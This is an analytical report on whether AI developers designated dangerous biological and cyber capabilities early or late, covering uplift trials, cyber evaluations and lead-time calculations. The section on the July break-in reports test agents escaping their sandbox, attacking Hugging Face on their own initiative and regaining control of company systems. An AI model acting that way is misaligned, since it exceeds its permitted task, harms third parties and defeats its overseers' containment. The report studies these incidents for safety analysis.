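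Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have somewhat lowered the chance of success, or more than doubled it.

### What a trial of this size could miss

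The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group (roughly 14 people) and 40% of the group with models (roughly 31) to complete the core tasks. Groups of 75 are large enough to detect a gap of that size, but too small when hardly anyone succeeds.

Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the group with models would have needed 13 successes for the difference to be significant under the test that Hong and colleagues used. If the models really doubled a novice's chance of success, from 6.6% to 13.2%, about ten of the 77 people in that group would be expected to succeed, so a trial of this size would usually miss the effect. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 350 people in each group.

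Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, was 36% if models doubled the odds of success and 73% if they tripled them.

The true success rate for novices with models was probably between 2% and 13%, by the researchers' method for such intervals, so most novices would fail under these conditions whichever models they used. Many forecasters had expected a higher rate. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results, including specialists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast for the group with models was 27%, or about 21 people, but only four succeeded. The virologists among the forecasters expected 40%.

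### The same generation of models on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with models. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly worked on one longer task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

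Overall, models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but those figures appear to be odds ratios. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5, still a large effect.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the laboratory troubleshooting questions on which o3 had beaten most virologists, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts working without models had scored 22.2%. On questions about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, novices without them 10.4% and experts 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them.

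The models made no clear difference on a long exercise in designing a virology experiment, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for that exercise, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, the models helped elsewhere partly by finding the right source, which is the skill in which ChatGPT agent most clearly improved on o3.

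### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is the gap between answering a well-posed question and doing the work by hand, which had already cast doubt on o3's virology scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

Participants' behavior in Active Site's laboratory fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image to one. More practice might have helped them. In the computer study, too, the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

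The models' bad advice added to the problems caused by poor lab technique and poor prompting. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (November 2026), also reports frequent incorrect advice, based on an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, an American think-tank.

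When a model crosses the threshold depends partly on why the novices failed. If they mainly lacked practical skill, better models might change little for years. If the main obstacle was bad advice, a later model could have crossed the threshold just by giving correct advice more often.

Both studies also leave out some of the steps needed to make a weapon. The computer study involved no laboratory work. Active Site supplied the materials and equipment, and its participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project, so even the nine people who finished had not shown that they could build a virus on their own. However, someone planning an attack could spend more than eight weeks and might choose an easier route. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills.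 Cell culture, where the models seemed to help most, is arguably one of those skills.

### How much help is "significant"?

Even a much larger trial would not settle whether a model had crossed a company's threshold, because the thresholds contain no number to compare with the trial's result. Anthropic's threshold required "significant" help, OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance and Google's a "substantial" increase in ability, but none of the companies defined these terms as a percentage or a ratio.

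The laboratory results from these 153 people can therefore support either answer. Four people succeeded at the core tasks with models and five without, which could suggest that the thresholds had not been crossed. However, Anthropic and OpenAI worded their thresholds in terms of help, and people with models got further at nearly every step and kept cells alive sooner, so the same trial could also suggest that the thresholds had been crossed.

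Anthropic set two limits, 2.8 times and 5 times, for one of its proxies, the trial of written plans. The laboratory estimate of 1.4 and the top of its interval are both under the first limit, while the computer study's factor of about 3.5 falls between the two. But Anthropic chose these limits for scores on written plans and had no particular reason to think they would suit cell culture or multiple-choice questions.

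In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and elsewhere, count uplift as "material" if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. They had non-experts write attack plans with and without a model. Reviewers sometimes rated the instructions in the assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Developers could therefore have reached different verdicts depending on whether their threshold was expert-level instruction or material uplift.

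Statistical significance is a poor substitute for an effect size, because it depends on how many people take part. If models multiply success at the core tasks by 1.4, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group to detect that effect reliably. A developer that took a non-significant result to mean that a model had not crossed the capability threshold could clear almost any model by running a small trial.

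Developers would do better to set uplift thresholds by starting from the harm. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. The median estimate of the risk of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A developer could decide how much added risk it would accept and work back to the corresponding uplift. The figures are guesses about a rare event, but outsiders could at least tell whether a trial had met a threshold based on them.

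### What the trials imply for the 2025 designations

The laboratory trial is evidence against late detection, because for eight weeks participants could freely use models that developers had cleared, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If any of the available models had greatly increased a novice's chances, more than four people should have finished. The trial also included Opus 4, so it somewhat supports the view that Anthropic's designation came early. The trial could have missed a moderate effect from either the cleared models or Opus 4.

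The computer study is evidence of late detection by more than one developer. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model's availability had no significant effect on the results. The uplift therefore came mostly from models that developers had cleared, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If that much uplift counts as meaningful help, at least one of the three designations was late, and perhaps all were. Most participants with models also showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, so the ordinary safeguards on those models would have offered little protection.

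Neither study gives much support to a lead time of zero, which requires the designated model to have been the first to cross the threshold. Showing this would require comparing that model with its predecessor, but both teams let participants switch freely between models. Hong and colleagues mention only GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 as additions during the trial, so their participants apparently never used ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The best evidence for a lead time of zero is still Anthropic's trial of written plans, in which Opus 4 clearly outperformed 3.7 Sonnet.

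The laboratory trial should carry more weight, because the thresholds concern making and using weapons, which people cannot do on a screen. Its participants were also fairly similar to the people Anthropic and OpenAI had in mind. Most were science or engineering undergraduates, whereas the novices who answered the written questions in the computer study came from the humanities and similar fields. Even so, only 22 of the 153 reported a bachelor's or master's degree, and a biology graduate would usually have spent more than two weeks in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

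On balance, the two studies make a late designation somewhat less likely than the models' test scores alone had suggested. They don't establish when any developer's models crossed the threshold, so the score remains "neither".

### Results that arrive after the next model

Hong and colleagues published their results 180 days after the last session and 272 days after Anthropic designated Opus 4. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro. In a post for METR (2026), someone who helped run the trial writes that companies typically plan to launch a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends, and that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was under way. The trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and cost $1.9 million.

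The post proposes running such trials about twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests developers use for each release are still reliable. A developer could then tighten the safeguards on a model already public. This would not work for open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b. The post also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, which is roughly what all three did in 2025.

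Two trials a year would still be too few to score most designations. In the 2025 cases, the difference between a late designation and a lead time of zero depends on gaps of about 45 to 130 days between releases. If researchers tested only the newest models every six months, they could learn that a model had crossed the threshold since the last trial, but not which one. To find out, they would have to give each model its own group of novices, and with tasks this hard, each group would need hundreds of people. Easier tasks would require fewer people but provide weaker evidence about weapons.

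No research group appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Among developers' own documents, the *Beam Model Technical Report* comes closest. It describes a small trial by Reflection, the company that makes Beam, in which novices used either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. According to the report, the participants had no laboratory access and the study was not statistically significant. The trial compared two models, so it was also not designed to show how much either one helps beyond the internet alone. Reflection reports that its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

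Expectations for such a trial differ. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of people with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. But they had just been surprised by how little the older models helped and may have overcorrected. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above o3's score. Rodriguez and colleagues contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones. DNA assembly was one of the two core tasks at which most people in Active Site's laboratory failed, so better advice on it could raise the success rate quickly.

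## OpenAI's cyber designations of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to finding that a model had crossed a cyber threshold. None of the biological designations of 2025 led to such a finding. OpenAI's earlier cyber designation, made in February 2026 for a lower threshold, is still unresolved.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's position on cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
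| November 19, 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, but later models expected to reach it "in the near future" |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" |
| August 7 | GPT-6 Astra, unreleased | Critical not ruled out |
| August 18 | GPT-6 Astra, unreleased | "May meet" Critical |
| September 1 | GPT-6 Astra, unreleased | "Meets" Critical |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Released, with the most advanced cyber functions restricted |

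OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-defended) targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real attacks.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical, the higher level. The first is to find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the product's maker doesn't yet know about. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

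### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold

The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published 78 days before the February designation, said that the model was below High but that OpenAI expected others to cross the threshold soon. In December, OpenAI added that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It still judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High, so it was not simply designating whichever model came next.

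GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first for which OpenAI could not rule out "High" cyber capability. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but on the same day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The system card is a better guide than Altman's post because it explains how OpenAI reached its decision.

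OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required skill in finding exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. It chose one test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold on each. Passing all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that failed any one was below High.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex, cleared | GPT-5.3-Codex, treated as High |
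|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: professional hacking puzzles | about equal | about equal |
| OpenAI: flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI: attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

Results changed most clearly on the simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. OpenAI gave the model 16 tries at each scenario and counted one success as a pass. GPT-5.3-Codex solved several scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, including one that earlier models had solved only with extra hints.

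But OpenAI had cleared GPT-5.2-Codex because the model was not consistent enough, and OpenAI measured consistency with the web application challenges. On that test, the decision was fragile, because the newer model scored only three percentage points higher. OpenAI ran 34 of these challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102.

There was also evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached High. OpenAI's ranges had no defenders to notice and stop an attack, and were tidier than real networks. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, tried GPT-5.3-Codex on a separate set of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none.

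Later models did better. According to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models on 95 hacking challenges since 2023. GPT-5.5 averaged a pass rate of 71.4% on the expert-level challenges, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. These challenges test skills separately, so the institute's cyber ranges are more relevant to the High designation. In July, OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's range results as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest release, could increasingly sustain complex attacks over long periods.

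| First OpenAI model to cross High in cyber | L, in days |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or an earlier model | −78 or lower |
| A GPT-5.2 model | −77 to −1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 |
| A later model | up to +210 |

The range in the last row has an upper limit because of Astra. A model that can attack hardened systems by itself surely also meets the definition of High, so if OpenAI is right about Astra, some OpenAI model had reached High by September 3. A lead time of zero or more seems most likely given Irregular's results, but nobody has shown which model reached High first.

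### From doubt to a finding

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6 and published it the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the company's doubt to expert assessments and to internal tests from "the past few days". OpenAI described the tests as preliminary but immediately tightened security around Astra and paused any internal work with it that did not meet the new requirements. The August statement was therefore a precautionary designation, even though OpenAI did not use the word "designating" until September.

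Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still reported only "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that further testing had led it "to conclude that Astra meets the critical threshold".

OpenAI's September finding that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cyber was affirmative. The best sign of this is that OpenAI treated biology differently in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra passed OpenAI's indicative scores on three of four biology tests, two of which may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High in biology as a precaution, and added that laboratory trials might change its mind. It attached no such reservation to the cyber finding. OpenAI has since amended the system card several times, but its list of changes up to September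 29 includes no change to the Critical finding.

Between August and September, OpenAI gathered more direct evidence of what Astra could do. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI wrote a new version using 20 serious flaws that researchers had only recently disclosed in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

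OpenAI's experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. It could then run commands on the computer running the browser and take full control of the operating system. High scores on puzzles had not settled the question in February, but these results are close to the definition of Critical.

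### Does Astra meet the definition?

The outside evidence is less clear. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The challenges use real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

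This conclusion seems to contradict OpenAI's, because both versions of the Critical threshold require hardened targets. Irregular and OpenAI may have used "hardened" differently. Irregular's browser test had an important layer of protection switched off, and Irregular noted that a complete attack would have needed a way past it. OpenAI reported that Astra had found such a way in OpenAI's own test. Different targets, more time or more expert help could easily have led to a different result.

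Irregular's difficulty categories are also rough predictions of how hard a challenge will be. Astra solved 39% of the challenges labelled "Hard" but only 30% of those labelled "Medium". Its failure at the top level is evidence of a limit but does not establish precisely where that limit is.

The September finding counts as confirmation, though the case would be stronger if an independent group had reached the same conclusion. A skeptic could also object that OpenAI has described too few successes to establish the ability to attack "many" critical systems, but OpenAI needed to show only that Astra met one of the two conditions, and it had little to gain from a finding that imposed stricter safeguards on its flagship model.

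Irregular's comparison also makes OpenAI's earlier decision to place Sol below Critical more credible, because OpenAI was apparently reacting to a large change in its models. Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol, and its average success rate on the multi-stage attacks was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

### The July break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. If that attack required Critical capability, OpenAI already had a Critical model 25 to 27 days before it raised the possibility that it had one.

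Astra did not take part in the incident. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that it never intended to release. The prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Sol played a smaller role. Another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training, regained control of some of OpenAI's systems on July 19. That model relied on material that other agents had left behind, so this is weaker evidence that it could do so on its own.

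Several critics thought the attack met the definition of Critical. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying "it looks awfully like" the internal model met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, agreed that it did on a plain reading of the text. But he pointed out that the definition requires zero-days of all severity levels, and that the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough.

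That objection affects only the first condition. The second requires a new strategy against a hardened target, whatever the severity of the flaws. The agents' task was only to solve the problems in a cyber test, and they chose for themselves to attack another company. OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of its threshold.

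There are still reasons to hesitate. OpenAI wrote that sentence as a warning to other organizations about their security, not as a ruling on the prototype. Hugging Face's systems were in commercial use, but that doesn't mean they were as well defended as the definition has in mind. The attack was also the work of many agents sharing what they learned, whereas the threshold describes what "the model" can do. (This last point is weak if a single user could run the same number of agents.)

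OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the Critical standard. In July it promised to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework. In August it wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including Sol, as High, and in September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so it does not appear to have designated the prototype as Critical. On the published evidence, the prototype probably met the second condition or came very close to it.

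OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in July, but the safeguards it had built for the public version were off during the test. In February, critics had complained that OpenAI omitted required protections against misbehavior by GPT-5.3-Codex during internal use. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. By July, OpenAI's agents clearly could. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had also missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

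### Early or late?

The answer depends partly on whether the crossing date is the day of public release or of first internal use. The table uses August 7 as the designation date.

| First model to cross Critical | Crossing date | L, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | Public release, September 3 | +27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public release, no later than July 25 | −13 or lower |
| Astra | Internal use, probably by August 7 | 0 or lower |
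| The research prototype | Internal use, no later than July 11 to 13 | −25 or lower |

Under the public-release rule used for the 2025 designations, OpenAI gave 27 days of warning if Astra was the first model to cross the threshold. The rule excludes the research prototype because the public never had access to it. This exclusion is hard to defend, because the threshold covers attacks without human help and the prototype had already attacked a real company.

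Internal use is the better basis for Critical because OpenAI's rules require safeguards for Critical models during development, and a model can cause this kind of harm before anyone buys access to it. By that measure, the August statement was probably not early, whichever model crossed the threshold first. If Astra was first, OpenAI most likely noticed within days, which is a good result for a test. If the prototype was first, OpenAI learned of the danger from an accident and was at least 25 days late.

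Astra probably had much the same ability throughout the 25 days between the August statement and the September finding, so those days were the time it took to prove the capability rather than advance warning of it. Some training continued in August, so the model could have improved, but OpenAI's doubt in the first week suggests that the model was already near or over the threshold.

If those days instead counted as notice of the September designation, OpenAI would have given 25 days' notice and, under the public-release rule, two days of lead time. It cannot claim both 27 days of lead time and 25 days of notice, because that would count most of August twice.

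OpenAI also lengthened the public lead time by delaying Astra while it improved the model's refusals and its monitoring. When it released the model on September 3, it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It had also restarted its largest training run on August 28, after adding new security requirements.

The date of the September finding may reflect when OpenAI's safeguards were ready as well as when the evidence became convincing. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, which gives the company a reason not to announce the finding until it has them. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

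### Why proof came sooner than in biology

Cyber evaluators can test a model on the whole task by asking it to break into a real browser in an isolated environment. They need no novices, living cells or restricted materials, and they can repeat the test many times in a few days. Active Site's laboratory trial, by contrast, took more than a year and covered only harmless substitutes for the real task.

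Cyber test results are also easier to interpret than biology results. A working attack on an up-to-date system proves that the model can produce one, even if it fails at many others. In biology, researchers need a comparison group to tell the model's help from luck. The Critical cyber threshold mostly avoids this need because it describes what a model can do alone.

Cyber evaluators can also replace a test more quickly. Security researchers constantly disclose new flaws, so OpenAI could test Astra on material from the previous few months. Google similarly kept its cyber rule-out for Gemini 3 Pro by commissioning harder simulated attacks.

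This advantage depends on the wording of the threshold. The High threshold requires a model to remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, and a successful attack in a laboratory doesn't show how much easier a criminal group's work would become. That helps explain why OpenAI could confirm within a month that Astra had reached Critical but has never established which of its models first crossed High.

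Running the whole task is also more dangerous than asking questions about it. The July break-in began as a cyber evaluation, with safeguards turned off so that OpenAI could see the models' full ability. Afterwards, OpenAI blocked that evaluation and restricted others until it could run them more safely.

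## The 2025 lead times under each reading

OpenAI eventually found that Astra had crossed a cyber threshold, but no developer has firmly confirmed that a model crossed the biological thresholds behind the three designations of 2025. The lead times for those designations therefore still depend on which model one assumes crossed first. The table uses the nearest main releases before and after each designation.

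| Designation in 2025 | L if the previous model crossed first | L if the designated model crossed first | L if the next model crossed first | Notice, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 22 | −87 | 0 | +75 | 87 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 17 | −92 | 0 | +21 | 142 or 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 1 | −45 | 0 | +109 | 0 |
| Average | −75 | 0 | +68 | |

The averages in the outer columns are 143 days apart. An analyst can get from one to the other by changing only the assumption about which model crossed first, without consulting any test results.

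Each average also assumes that the same answer holds for all three developers, which may not be true. Suppose the first models to cross were Opus 4 at Anthropic, o3 at OpenAI and Gemini 3 Pro at Google. The lead times would be 0, −92 and +109 days. The average would be about +6, which looks like nearly perfect timing even though OpenAI would have been three months late and Google more than three months early. The companies' thresholds also differ, so even a correct average would combine three slightly different measurements.

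OpenAI's cyber designations need their own table. They concern other dangers, and including them would give one company three of the five cases.

| Designation in 2026 | L if an earlier model crossed first | L if the designated model crossed first | L if a later model crossed first | Notice, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (High), February 5 | −1 or lower | 0 | up to +210 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Critical), August 7 | −13 or lower | +27 | excluded by OpenAI's finding | 0 |

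Astra's lead time is +27 days, compared with zero for the other models, because OpenAI published its doubt about Astra's capabilities 27 days before releasing it. The 2025 designations all came on release day.

### Why the true averages could lie further out

The outer figures in the 2025 table are the values closest to zero. If an even earlier model had crossed the threshold, the designation would have come longer after the crossing than the table shows. The lead time would be below −142 days for OpenAI if deep research had already crossed, and about −130 days for Google if the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Using −142, −130 and Anthropic's −87, the average falls from −75 to about −120 days.

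The early values could also be much too low. If Opus 4.7 was the first Anthropic model to cross the threshold, the lead time for Opus 4 is more than 300 days. That alone would raise the average from +68 to at least +143. OpenAI's +21 is correct only if GPT-5 crossed OpenAI's threshold, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it did. The range from −75 to +68 is therefore not a margin of error.

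Google's values have changed the most since August 2025. In November, Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, which removes the value of zero and makes −45 very unlikely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a safety document for a smaller model, adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach any critical level. It concludes that 3.6 Flash was also unlikely to reach one, because the model had no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant fields. Google published the document on July 21, 2026, so by Google's account the lead time is more than 354 days.

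However, Google DeepMind (2025) had "sharpened" its critical levels in September, so a later model could have met the August definition but not the new one. A scorer who judges each designation by the wording in force when it was made should therefore keep +109 as the smallest early value, and note that Google would put it above 354.

If we accept Google's figure of 354 days early, and Anthropic was 87 days late and OpenAI 92 days late, the three designations were early by an average of 58 days, even though two of them were late.

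### Long notice and a late designation

Notice and lead time can point in opposite directions because notice doesn't depend on the crossing date. If W is the date of the developer's first public warning, then:

notice + L = (D − W) + (C − D) = C − W

The sum is the time from the public warning to the crossing. For OpenAI, if o3 was the first model to cross, the sum is 142 − 92, or 50 days. OpenAI would have warned the public in February, released a dangerous model 50 days later and taken another 92 days to designate one. If we count from OpenAI's more specific statement in June, the sum is 29 − 92, or −63 days, so the warning would have come about two months after the crossing.

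Anthropic's lead time is zero if Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model to cross the threshold, because the company would have published its forecast about the next model in the safety report for a model that had already crossed. Google gave no advance notice, because it announced its biological alert on the same day as the designation.

A developer doesn't always deserve credit for long notice, because each day it postpones a designation after warning the public adds a day to its notice and takes a day off its lead time. If OpenAI had designated o3 in April, its notice would have been only 50 days, but its lead time would have improved by 92 days whichever model crossed first. A developer with long notice and a negative lead time knew that danger was near and still cleared the model that crossed, which is arguably worse than being surprised.

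### Adding probabilities

An analyst who wants one number can give each possibility a probability and take the weighted average. For Opus 4, using the values nearest zero, the calculation is:

score = (−87 × chance that the previous model crossed first) + (0 × chance that Opus 4 did) + (75 × chance that the next model did)

With invented probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, the score is −17.4 + 0 + 30, or about +13 days. With 40%, 40% and 20%, it is −34.8 + 0 + 15, or about −20 days. Changing the probabilities changes the designation from early to late, although Anthropic's test results are the same in both calculations.

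The same weights also give different results for different developers.

| Invented chances (previous, designated, next) | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 40% | +13 | −10 | +35 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | −20 | −33 | +4 |

OpenAI's score is negative in both rows and Google's is positive in both, although the analyst holds the same beliefs about all three companies. The difference comes from their release calendars. GPT-5 followed ChatGPT agent by 21 days, so a later crossing adds little to OpenAI's score, while an earlier one subtracts 92 days. OpenAI's score would be positive only if the analyst thought a later crossing more than four times as likely as an earlier one, whereas Google's would be positive even if the analyst thought it a little under half as likely.

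These scores also depend on using the values nearest zero. In the second row, replacing Opus 4's +75 with +300 changes its score from −20 to +25. A less artificial example uses one researcher's guess that o3 had a 35% chance of meeting OpenAI's High threshold. If we assign the other 65% to GPT-5, the score for ChatGPT agent is about −19 days. If we assign it to some later model instead, the score is positive if the crossing comes at least 50 days after the agent's release. A crossing that late is quite possible, because OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High only as a precaution and never found that it had crossed the threshold.

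The developers' statements don't supply the missing probabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He thought Opus 4 was close enough that Anthropic could not rule the risk out, which is consistent with a zero or positive lead time. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says that acting ahead of time let the company refine its safeguards "before we needed them". That phrase assumes the designation was early, which Anthropic had not established.

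Analysts could derive probabilities from test results if they knew, for example, how often a model that raises scores on written plans by a factor of 2.5 also gives novices significant help in a laboratory. Estimating that would require trials that test many models separately, but the trials so far have let participants use a mix of models.

Weighted scores are still useful for exposing a disagreement. If two analysts score Opus 4 at +13 and −20, they can compare their probabilities and see that they disagree about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a question that further evidence could answer. If they published the scores without the probabilities, the analysts would appear to have measured different things.

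### Changing the counting rules

Some of the choices behind the averages matter much more than others. The table recalculates the 2025 averages after one change at a time.

| Change | Previous model first | Designated model first | Next model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −75 | 0 | +68 |
| Leave out Claude Opus 4 | −69 | 0 | +65 |
| Leave out ChatGPT agent | −66 | 0 | +92 |
| Leave out Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | −90 | 0 | +48 |
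| Date Gemini 2.5 Pro from its March launch | −103 | 0 | +68 |
| Date every crossing 30 days before release | −105 | −30 | +38 |
| Allow for two minor releases | −75 | 0 | +54 |
| Count Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 as extra cases | −100 | −19 | +41 |

Leaving out any one case doesn't change the sign of an average. It moves the late average by at most 15 days and the early average by at most 24, while changing the assumption about who crossed first moves the average by about 70 days in either direction. This doesn't make the averages reliable, because all three cases share the same uncertainty, which remains when one is removed.

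Deep Think belongs with the other two models because Google DeepMind could not rule out that it had reached the critical level itself. Google's 2025 cyber alert does not belong with them, since an alert is a weaker finding than a designation.

The comparison may become harder. Google DeepMind now includes a safety margin when it decides whether to apply its "cannot rule out" label, to allow for the limits of its tests and of its understanding of how attacks might happen. A larger margin would lead to earlier designations without any change in the models.

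**Dating models from internal use.** None of the three companies has published when its staff began using the 2025 models, so the 30 days in the table are invented. OpenAI's smallest early value, a 21-day lead, is the most fragile because it disappears if staff were already using GPT-5 on July 17, when the company designated ChatGPT agent.

The cyber series has better dates, and the same change there reduces Astra's lead time from +27 days to zero or lower. Public release remains the better choice for the biological thresholds. Google also runs its early warning tests for a new model's first external deployment, so its promise of notice is easiest to check against that date.

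**Counting every later model.** Every later release, including minor ones, could count as a candidate for the first to cross the threshold. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, so including it would reduce the smallest early value from +21 to +19. Google published a safety document for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use on October 7, 2025, six weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, so including that model would reduce Google's value from +109 to +67. Neither model is a likely candidate, and including both lowers the average only from +68 to +54.

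Such a list should use release dates, which are not always easy to find. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the date the company published or last updated each document. Its date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is June 27, 2025, ten days after the model became generally available, and using that date would change the lead time from −45 days to −35. Its date for Gemini 4 Argon is October 13, 2026, although The Indian Express reported the model's introduction on September 30.

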